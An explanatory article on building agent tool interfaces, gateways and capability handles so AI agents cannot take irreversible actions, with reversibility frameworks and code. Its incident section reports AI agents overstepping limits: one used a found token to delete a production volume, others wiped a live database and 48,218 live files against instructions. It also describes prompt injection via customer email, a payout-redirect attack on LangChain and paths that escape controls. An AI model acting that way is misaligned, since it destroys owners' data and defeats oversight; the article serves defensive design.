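# Designing Action Interfaces So That AI Agents Cannot Take Irreversible Actions

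## What is the difference between forbidding an operation and leaving it out of the interface?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Companies let agents edit databases, pay out money and send email. Some of these actions are irreversible operations, meaning that nobody concerned can restore the earlier state with the means and time they have. A developer who wants to keep an agent from performing such an operation can tell the model not to do it, or can build the software around the model so that the operation does not go through, whatever text the model produces. The ideas behind the second approach come largely from computer security, where engineers were working out how to contain untrusted programs well before language models existed.

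### From the model's text to an effect

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, the model chooses when and how to call them, and ordinary code carries them out. The harness is the software that turns the model's requests into real actions and returns the results. Ji's *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) lists its functions, including assembling the text the model reads, offering tools, validating tool calls and passing them on, enforcing policies, and recording effects.

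Take a shop whose support agent has access to a customer database, a payment provider and an email service. The manager asks the agent to close 1,200 dormant accounts, refund the balance on each and notify the owners. Closing an account means marking it closed so that nobody can log in; the shop wants to keep the records themselves. Before the work starts, the harness gives the model a tool schema for each tool, a machine-readable definition of the tool's name, its arguments and their permitted values. In the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the schema for closing an account might look like this:

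```json
{
  "name": "close_account",
  "description": "Mark one dormant account as closed",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "account_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["account_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

When the model gets to a particular customer, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments:

```json
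{ "name": "close_account", "arguments": { "account_id": "C-20417" } }
```

At this point the account has not changed. The harness reads the name and the arguments, finds the function that the shop's programmers wrote for that tool, and runs it. The function logs in to the database with a credential that the shop supplied and changes one field in one row. That change is an effect, a change that a tool call makes outside the model. The harness then returns a result, and the model writes its next call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each result carries the identifier of the request it answers. The loop runs until the model stops requesting tools. If every dormant account holds a balance, the shop's task produces 3,600 effects.

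The model's text therefore has an effect only if the harness acts on it. A model can write a correct database command for deleting the customer table, but the command does nothing if no tool executes database commands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about tools in general, that being able to describe an action is different from being able to perform it. Whoever writes the layer that maps a model's output to executable operations determines what the agent can do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, calls this layer the "action interface".

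### Forbidden, refused, absent

Suppose the shop wants to make sure that its agent never deletes a customer record. It has three grades of restriction to choose from.

A designer can forbid deletion by giving the agent a working `delete_customer` tool and instructing it never to use that tool. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such an instruction makes the action less likely, but no mechanism stops the model if it goes ahead. The model may misread the instruction or follow a contrary command planted in a customer's email. The instruction may also drop out of the text that the model reads. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts a case in which, by the user's account, an agent lost her order to wait for approval when it summarised its own history, and then deleted her emails. Warning labels on tools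 are no stronger than instructions unless other software acts on them. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats such marks as advisory.

The shop can instead refuse deletion by having a check outside the model reject the call. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives an example in *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026). All of the agent's calls go to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that applies fixed rules to each call. His example rule, for a refund tool, permits a refund only if the caller has signed in as `refund-agent` and the amount in the call is less than 500. The model's instructions and memory do not affect how the gateway applies the rule.

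The rule guarantees only that arithmetic. It doesn't specify a currency, so the limit's actual value depends on the unit the refund tool uses. It also doesn't count refunds, so the shop's agent could issue 1,200 refunds of 499 each, totaling 598,800, without breaking it. Brooker also describes a tighter policy in words, with refunds capped at the original purchase price and limited to one per order. The gateway would need order records to enforce that policy, whereas the printed rule depends only on the caller and the contents of the call.

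A similar gateway rule could reject every call to `delete_customer`. A deletion would then require two failures: the model makes the call, and either the rule is too loose, the gateway has a bug, or the request reaches the database without going through the gateway. Brooker addresses the last possibility by having the agent's environment block network traffic to anywhere except the gateway.

Finally, the shop can leave deletion out of the interface. The model can still write `delete_customer`, but no code implements it. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server returns an "Unknown tool" error, the same class of error as a malformed request. A tool that exists but rejects a call because it breaks a business rule returns a different kind of error, which the specification recommends passing to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. A refusal therefore leaves the agent with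 a working tool and some information about which arguments the tool might accept.

Ji makes the same distinction in formal logic. An action can remain in the description of what the agent can do while a law blocks it in certain states. Alternatively, the designer can unload the module that contains the action, which removes the action and the laws about its effects from the description.

Hiding a tool from the model does not remove the operation from the interface. If the harness drops `delete_customer` from the list it shows the model, but the server still runs the function for anyone who sends its name, the operation is only unlisted. Even removing the function is not enough if another tool can still delete data. For example, `execute_sql`, one of the illustrative tools in the protocol's own documentation, accepts any database query as a string, including a deletion. The code behind `close_account`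 might also delete the row instead of marking it closed. Brooker cautions that limiting an agent's tools works only if those tools have no unexpected side effects.

The trusted base is the code, settings and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. When the shop forbids deletion, the trusted base includes the model. When the shop refuses deletion, it contains the rule, the gateway and the network settings. When deletion is absent, it contains the code behind the remaining tools and everyone who can add a new one. A gateway can leave an operation out as well as refuse it, because it can control which tools a given agent has and which uses of them are acceptable.

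Leaving an operation out of the interface has drawbacks too. Somebody has to decide in advance what a task will need, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that removing credentials beforehand can take away permissions the task legitimately requires. Checking at run time avoids that mistake but relies on an enforcement layer that an attacker could in theory get around. An operation also can't be left out when it is the purpose of the task. The shop's agent has to send money and email, and the shop cannot count on getting either back.

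These measures also don't distinguish right calls from wrong ones among those the interface allows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that a structured call lets a service authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and keep a record. But valid arguments can still be mistaken. If the model writes C-20471 instead of C-20417, the harness closes the wrong customer's account. Kaptein and colleagues point out a related problem with sequences of actions. An agent allowed to read a database and send email can leak the data, though each permission is harmless alone.

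### Whose authority the agent uses

Whether an agent can delete data depends as much on the credentials behind its tools as on the tool list, and those credentials are often far broader than the task requires. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen observes that agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who set them up, because defining narrower ones is tedious. If a senior engineer installs the shop's agent under her own database login, any command that reaches the database runs with her rights, including the right to drop the customer table.

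Security researchers use the term ambient authority for power that a program has because of who runs it and can use on anything it can name. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone judged worthy. File access on Unix works this way. A program gives the operating system a file's name without a credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. If an agent's account has permission to delete a table, the agent needs only the table's name to delete it.

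*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles that address the problem. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. The shop's agent needs to read dormant accounts, mark them closed, refund their balances and write to their owners. A database login with those rights but no right to delete would stop a deletion even if a programmer had carelessly left an `execute_sql` tool in the interface.

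Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this rule to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They also require the system to reliably identify where each request comes from, and they advise designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

Agents make complete mediation hard because tool calls are only one of the ways they act. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths from an agent's harness to an effect and worked out which paths each of eight arrangements of controls would check. An ordinary gateway checks one path, tool calls sent over HTTP. Routing all tool servers through the gateway raises the number to three, and a harness's own permission system covers five. Five paths escape every control above the operating-system kernel,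 including background processes that keep running after a call returns and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler. A control inside the kernel could in principle check 13 paths, but it would register low-level events, such as a file being opened, without showing which tool call caused them.

Most of these figures come from analysis, but test runs exercised four of the 15 paths and agreed with the analysis on all four. With both a permission system and a gateway in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls in the test workload, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked. The one kernel-level product in the test missed all seven tool calls because it had no hooks for them. Toyoda and colleagues also warn that "checked" means only that an action went through a control, which may still have decided wrongly. How much the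 gaps matter depends on what the agent can reach through them. The gap is serious if an agent can run shell commands on a machine that holds the shop's database password. In an isolated environment like Brooker's, with no password and no exit except the gateway, an unchecked file write does little harm to the shop.

### Unavailable through a given boundary

When an operation is unavailable, it is unavailable through a particular boundary, such as a tool list, a gateway, a database login or a network filter. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the location of the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects the system can block. The grade of restriction can differ between boundaries. If the shop agent has no deletion tool and its database login lacks the right to delete, the database would refuse a deletion request made with that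 login by another route, but deletion would remain fully available through the administrator's console.

The console matters because the agent can email the administrator and ask them to delete the accounts, and the administrator might do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of read-only database access, which prevents the agent from modifying the database directly but may leave other routes to harm if the agent's output influences people or passes to systems with broader permissions. A claim that an agent "cannot delete records" is incomplete unless it identifies the boundary and the people and systems outside it that can still act.

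### Four mechanisms

Earlier research trained agents to prefer reversible actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a puzzle in which the agent should take a longer path rather than push a box irretrievably into a corner. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reduces an agent's reward when its actions put other states out of reach. Such training changes what an agent tends to choose but leaves every action open to it, whereas interface design changes what its choices can bring about.

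Interface design relies mainly on four mechanisms. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specific operations on it, so an agent that holds only the capability to mark accounts closed has no way to delete one. Typed tool definitions restrict what a call can express, for instance by accepting an account number but providing no field for a database command. Rollback restores a recorded earlier state after an action. In holding until commit, the harness records an effect and releases it only after a separate decision to go ahead.

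Capabilities and typed definitions can remove an operation from the interface, while rollback and holding leave it in. With rollback, the agent deletes the record, and the shop can restore it for as long as it keeps a usable copy. With holding, the deletion waits for a reviewer's approval, much as miclchen proposes that an agent's emails should stay drafts until a reviewer has looked at them. If the reviewer approves a batch of 1,200 changes without noticing the deletion among them, the harness deletes the record.

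## What makes an operation irreversible?

After the harness deletes a customer record, an administrator can restore it within the hour if last night's backup still contains it, but nobody can restore it if the only backup was on a disk that the agent has erased. The command may be the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from its name alone which operations need special treatment.

### The planning definition

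*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical definition of reversibility from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. An action that changes the state from *s* to *s′* is reversible in *s* if some sequence of available actions leads from *s′* back to *s*.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the state in which it is taken. Suppose the shop's software offers a `reopen_account` call. Closing account C-20417 is reversible if reopening it restores every field that closing changed. But if closing the account ends a customer discount that the shop no longer grants, the closure is irreversible.

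Kang and colleagues note that later planning research also distinguishes uniform from non-uniform reversibility. An action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it from every state under consideration. Overwriting a customer's address is not uniformly reversible, because the call that undoes it must contain the old address, which differs from customer to customer.

The planner's model contains a full description of *s*, so the planner can look up the old address. In a live database, by contrast, an agent that deletes a row may delete the only record of what the row contained. Some insert command would recreate the row exactly, but without a backup, nobody would know which values to insert.

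### Who can undo it, until when, and at what cost

The planning definition also doesn't specify who carries out the reversing sequence. An action may be reversible for the company that hosts a database but irreversible for the customer who owns the data, if only the company can access the backups.

Whether an operation can be reversed also depends on how much time has passed. For example, miclchen notes that Gmail lets a user take back a sent message for 30 seconds, and Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. Reversing an operation can also do serious harm, as when an employer withdraws a job offer. Other people may have already seen the effect or acted on it, as when someone reads a Slack message before the user deletes it. A change that triggers an automatic process elsewhere may have consequences that are harder to undo than the change itself.

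A more useful definition therefore specifies who can restore the earlier state, by when, and with how much effort. For example, somebody at the shop might be able to reverse an operation with two hours' work, provided they finish by Friday. The designer must also decide what counts as part of the state. Reopening an account restores the contents of the customer table, but if the state also includes what customers know, the shop can't undo sending an email once a customer has read it.

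### Four losses in 2026

The best-documented of the four incidents struck PocketOS, a company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request. This deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

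Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains and wrote that he had no idea it could delete volumes. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the token was account-scoped, the broadest kind, with access to everything in the customer's account. The two disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no token that would have allowed only changes to domains.

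Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and that his latest recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has configured any. He added that the deletion had cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it back.

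For three days, though, Crane and the rental firms had to act as if the data were gone. The morning after the deletion, a Saturday, the firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway later restored the database, but that didn't undo Saturday's disruption.

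The second incident also destroyed a production database, though no command in it had "delete" in its name. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post from July. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and then rebuilds step by step. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database.

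Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including the users, the reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated rebuilding instructions did not mention them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and data that survived elsewhere, but had to rebuild the site and reload its data. Antipov names no credential beyond the direct connection and its excessive rights.

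In September, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to refresh a "mirror", a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions were to leave the original working environment alone. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and erased the files there.

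The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds. No account mentions a special credential; the script evidently ran with the file access that programs on the developer's machine already had. It also damaged the project's history, which the version-control program Git kept in a folder inside the project. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no current copy on a remote server, and neither report describes a recovery. Everything known about the case comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

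In the October case, even the agent's role is disputed. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished cut of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Landymore points out that her denial does not rule out AI involvement. Neither side identified the command or credential used.

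According to both accounts, the finished cut is lost. Lindqvist called the failed backup the big problem. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, which gives TV4 a season to show but does not restore the old files. TV4 has postponed the premiere from 22 November to next year.

### Why backups mattered more than the command

In each case, how much was lost depended on whether there was a usable copy that the operation could not delete. `volumeDelete` could delete PocketOS's volume backups but not the copies at another site. The website developer had partial copies elsewhere and could recover most of the data. The Windows developer's Git history was in the same folder tree as the files it was supposed to protect. Mastiff had a backup system, but it hadn't worked.

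Four incidents that attracted press coverage are a poor sample, since quietly reversed deletions seldom make the news. Railway's support forum allows a closer comparison, because the host stays the same while the operation varies. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, the customer antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported sending the same `volumeDelete` request for the wrong volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the customer had used the dashboard, Railway would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a restoration link. The forum later closed the thread automatically, with no recovery recorded.

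The next day, in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026), a thread about another loss, Railway's support bot wrote that the company had no infrastructure snapshots beyond those that customers configure. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's disaster backups. A careful designer who went by the employee's and the bot's answers would have classed `volumeDelete` as irreversible. PocketOS did get its data back, but the designer would still have been right, because customers cannot rely on a copy that the host says does not exist.

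After the incident, Railway kept the operation's name but changed what it does. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, volumes deleted through the programming interface now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. The delay covers only volume deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad had lost production data to a database command, and a respondent explained that Railway could not help because the volume was intact and nothing had gone wrong on the host's side. A reply in *Production Data Loss*, a thread opened by muckenhammer-create (2026), said that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one cannot.

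According to Railway's documentation, scheduled volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deleting the volume, and wiping a volume also deletes its backups. So a customer who drops a table can recover it only if they had scheduled backups, even though the command is the same either way.

### How designers classify operations

An interface designer needs categories that software can apply before an action runs. Database researchers faced this problem first. In 1978, Jim Gray distinguished actions that a database system can undo from real-world actions that it cannot, such as handing out cash. The distinction reflects what the system controls, which includes the fields it stores but not cash that a customer has taken.

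Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, divide the region between these poles. L3M is a harness that rates each class of effect, such as writing files or using the network, at one of four undo levels:

- A read-only effect changes nothing.
- The harness can restore what was there before a reversible effect.
- After an agent-reversible effect, the harness can restore the agent's own state, but the outside world may already have seen what happened.
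- An irreversible effect is one that the harness cannot undo.

A tool that uses several classes gets the weakest level among them. L3M rates an operation as reversible only if there is a proof that undoing it restores exactly the earlier state, which is the planning definition with a single reversing step. The proof holds only under certain conditions. The undo of a file edit will not run if somebody has changed the file since, and it relies on saved content that lasts only until Git's routine clean-up removes it.

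L3M uses the undo levels to decide which calls need review, but it exempts tools whose reach a human has limited in advance. Pushing code to a named server is irreversible, yet by default the agent may do it without review because a human chose the server. Eisenach and colleagues state that the resulting tier shows where review is applied, not whether an operation is harmless. If the shop's email tool used L3M's network class and could contact only the shop's email service, the agent could send 1,200 irreversible emails without review.

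Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe their system, Atomix, as building on Gray's classification. Atomix sorts effects by whether they can be undone and whether they can be delayed. Undoing includes compensation, a second action that offsets one that cannot be erased, such as a refund for a charge. Atomix runs reversible effects, such as database writes, immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It delays bufferable effects, such as changes to local files, and then applies them together. It holds back irreversible effects, such as emails and money transfers, until the whole task is ready.

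Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the classes with a holiday booking. A flight hold is refundable, a hotel reservation can be cancelled for a fee, and a confirmation email cannot be recalled. Atomix labels purchases like the hotel room reversible with cost. If the booking fails, it reports the unrecovered fee as "unresolved" rather than treating the cancellation as a full reversal. Mohammadi and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can see a reversible effect before the task has finished. If the shop's agent closes an account and Atomix reopens it ten minutes later, a customer who tried to log in during that time was still locked out.

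The shop's task shows how much L3M and Atomix can differ. The table's L3M column uses the closest effect classes that L3M's designers list, which are running database queries on a remote cluster for the first two steps and network access for the other two.

| Step | L3M undo level | Atomix effect class |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dormant accounts | Irreversible, because the class covers every kind of query | No effect, only a record of what the agent read |
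| Mark an account closed | Irreversible | Reversible by a call that reopens the account |
| Refund the balance | Irreversible | Irreversible as a transfer, though some payment services qualify for a class that runs at once |
| Email the owner | Irreversible | Irreversible |

L3M and Atomix agree about the email but disagree about closing the account, because L3M rates what the harness can restore by itself, while Atomix counts any compensating call that a programmer has supplied. Both ratings are correct, since the L3M harness has no copy of the remote table and cannot put the old value back, but the shop's own software can reopen the account. The shop could define a narrower class for account changes in L3M. To rate that class reversible, the shop would need to prove that making and then undoing a change restores the exact original state. It would also need to trust that the live database,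 where other employees are making changes, behaves as the proof assumes.

The refund is harder to classify. Atomix has an optional class for payment services that accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Effects in this class are handled like reversible ones and run immediately. But the key only prevents the shop from accidentally paying a customer twice; it can't recover a refund sent to the wrong customer. Programmers could reasonably choose different classes for the same tool, depending on whether they had duplicate or mistaken payments in mind.

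### A graded score

Kang and colleagues replace the category with a number between 0 and 1. In their system, POLAR, a human curator uses five relations to describe how each tool's effects can be undone. Each description has a weight *w* that represents the curator's confidence in it. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| Relation | Score of the reversing step | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
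| Exact inverse | *w* | Reopening a closed account |
| Reversible within a bound | *w* if the bound holds now, otherwise 0 | Cancelling a refund that the payment provider has not yet paid out |
| Compensation with a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Charging a customer again after a mistaken refund |
| Irreversible use | 0 | Redeeming a single-use voucher |
| External side effect | 0 | Emailing a customer |

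Before the agent makes a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. In its strictest mode, POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the curator is 90% confident that a new charge offsets a mistaken refund and sets the loss at 0.3 because some customers will dispute the charge. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, so POLAR blocks the refund. It would let the agent close an account if the exact inverse scored 0.95.

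Unlike a simple reversible or irreversible label, a graded score can distinguish a cancellation fee from a total loss. But it combines the size of the loss and the curator's uncertainty in one number. An action scores 0.80 if the curator is sure it will lose a fifth of its value, but also if the curator is 80% sure it can be undone completely. A shop might accept a small known loss far more readily than a one-in-five chance of a total loss.

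The weakest-step rule also ignores quantity. Reversing 1,200 wrong charges at a small loss each scores the same as reversing one, although reversing all 1,200 could occupy the shop's staff for weeks. Kang and colleagues describe the reversing sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect, and say it does not prove that recovery will succeed.

### Why one label per tool fails

The simplest design gives each tool a fixed label, such as "destructive" or "safe". That label is correct only if the tool is equally reversible whatever arguments the agent supplies and whatever state the system is in. Three of the 2026 incidents involved operations that do not meet this condition.

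The effect of `prisma migrate diff` depends on its arguments. The command is harmless when the shadow database it is given is a scratch copy, but destructive when it is the live database. A safeguard that checks only the command's name would have to either block every use or allow the destructive one. Prisma, the company behind the tool, has made it refuse the most destructive commands from a detected agent until a human consents.

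In the September incident, a script that deletes everything under a given folder erased the live project because the folder contained junctions. If the folder had contained only ordinary files, the same command would have removed only the old copy. A reviewer who read the script and the folder's name but didn't check the folder's contents could have approved it in good faith.

`volumeDelete` is different again, because its reversibility could change even if the arguments and the customer's data stayed the same. Railway changed its own service, so a label that was right in mid-April was wrong by May. Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how the customer tries to undo it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes customers who reattached a volume they had deleted by mistake, but the volume was still scheduled for deletion and they could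 not browse its files.

A designer can keep a fixed label for each tool by basing it on the worst the tool can do. L3M's shell tool runs arbitrary commands, so L3M treats every use of it as irreversible, even a text search that changes nothing. This causes unnecessary review, which L3M reduces by pointing the agent to a separate read-only search tool. Labelling a tool by its usual behaviour avoids the extra review but fails to flag the unusual call that does damage.

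The alternative is to judge each call as the agent makes it. Atomix wraps each tool in code called an adapter, which describes a call's effect and the resources it may touch. The adapter's developer could therefore make the label depend on the call's arguments. If the adapter cannot determine in advance which resource a call will touch, it can list a wider set and narrow it later. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that Atomix's guarantees depend on these descriptions being correct. For example, an adapter that listed only the mirror folder as the September script's target would have been wrong about 48,218 files.

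At every turn, POLAR rebuilds a description of the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, and checks its bounds against that description. It can therefore handle a refund that the shop can cancel only before the provider pays it out. But POLAR can check only facts in the description, and it does not simulate the full state after the action. If the description listed folders without marking which were junctions, POLAR would not detect that the script was about to leave the mirror.

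Even a correct label goes out of date. Railway currently lets customers recover a deleted volume for 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at noon on Monday, the customer can recover it on Tuesday, but by Wednesday afternoon can restore the data only from another copy.

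## How do capabilities keep destructive authority out of an agent's hands?

A program in a capability system can affect only what its capabilities let it reach. Capabilities therefore offer a systematic way to ensure that the shop's agent cannot delete anything. The shop then needs no label rating how reversible a deletion is, which matters because such labels can be wrong or out of date.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) traces the idea of capabilities to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who in 1966 described a supervisor, the forerunner of today's operating-system kernel, for computers that ran several people's programs at once. The supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list,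 but only the supervisor can change the list, so a number with no entry behind it gives no access. The same arrangement suits a language model, which can write any text, because the harness can look that text up in a table the model cannot edit.

### The confused deputy

The standard argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounted it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years after it happened:

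1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
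4. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it. Its request to the operating system contained only a file name, so it could not indicate which authority it was using.

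Hardy could not find a good check to add to the compiler. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A check for the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

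An access list, which states who may use a given resource, does not solve the problem either. Suppose Tymshare had put the compiler on the list for STAT but not the one for BILL. The billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file, since the operating system would have let the compiler write there. If Tymshare had required both the user and the compiler to be on the list, the compiler could no longer have recorded statistics when an ordinary user ran it.

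With capabilities, the compiler starts with a capability to write to STAT, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one, even if they know the file's name. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority," meaning that a program cannot point to a resource without also holding the right to use it.

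An agent that reads a shop's customer emails and can also make payments is in the same position as the compiler, because an outsider's text can determine the arguments of a call that runs with the shop's credential. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, demonstrated this with LangChain, a common framework for building agents. A scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework ran the call against a mock payment system. Mellafe Zuvic also inspected the code of LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents. Like LangChain, they let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised.

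### How a program can obtain a reference

Miller and Shapiro describe a stricter form of the idea, the object-capability model. Programs consist of objects, and an object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. The reference identifies the other object and is also the permission to use it. An object can have a reference for one of four reasons:

- It held the reference when the system started.
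- It created the other object and received the only reference to it.
- Its own creator gave it the reference at the start.
- A third object that could already reach both of them sent it the reference in a message.

It follows that "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references leads from the agent to the delete operation, no series of messages can create one. A designer can therefore use the initial references to work out what an agent could ever reach, without predicting what the model will do.

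Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to look them up, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` could do its job with no other file access, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all of the user's rights.

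The model holds only if programs cannot get around the references, so the programming language must prevent programs from forging pointers, reading another object's private state, or communicating through shared global variables. Miller and Shapiro note that C++ and Java do not meet these conditions. They also make an exception for plain data such as numbers, including private keys, which anyone can have by working out the value. A password or an access token is data in this sense, so an agent that reads one in a file has it.

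### A narrower handle for the shop's agent

The shop's harness starts with a full database connection, which can do anything to the customer table. The agent only needs to read the 1,200 dormant accounts and mark them closed. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one before handing it on is called attenuation. In Python, the shop's programmers could write it like this:

```python
def make_handle(db, dormant_ids, expires_at, calls_left):
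    def check(account_id):
        nonlocal calls_left
        if db is None or now() >= expires_at or calls_left == 0:
            raise Refused()
        if account_id not in dormant_ids:
            raise Refused()
        calls_left -= 1

    def read(account_id):
        check(account_id)
        return db.query("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = ?", account_id)

    def close(account_id):
        check(account_id)
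        db.execute("UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = ?",
                   account_id)

    def revoke():
        nonlocal db
        db = None

    return {"read": read, "close": close}, revoke
```

The harness holds `db` and `revoke` and gives the model only `read` and `close` as tools. Reading and closing every account takes 2,400 calls, so the shop sets `calls_left` to 2,400 and `expires_at` to two hours from now. The model cannot use these tools to delete anything, because neither function contains a command that deletes. The other limits work by rejecting calls. For example, if the model writes C-20471 instead of C-20417 and customer C-20471 is active, the handle rejects the call.

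Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. The wrapper still holds the full connection, so it has permission to delete records. The agent lacks the authority to delete them only because the wrapper's code never does so. A reviewer cannot rule out deletion just by checking which programs hold references to which others, so the wrapper's code belongs to the trusted base.

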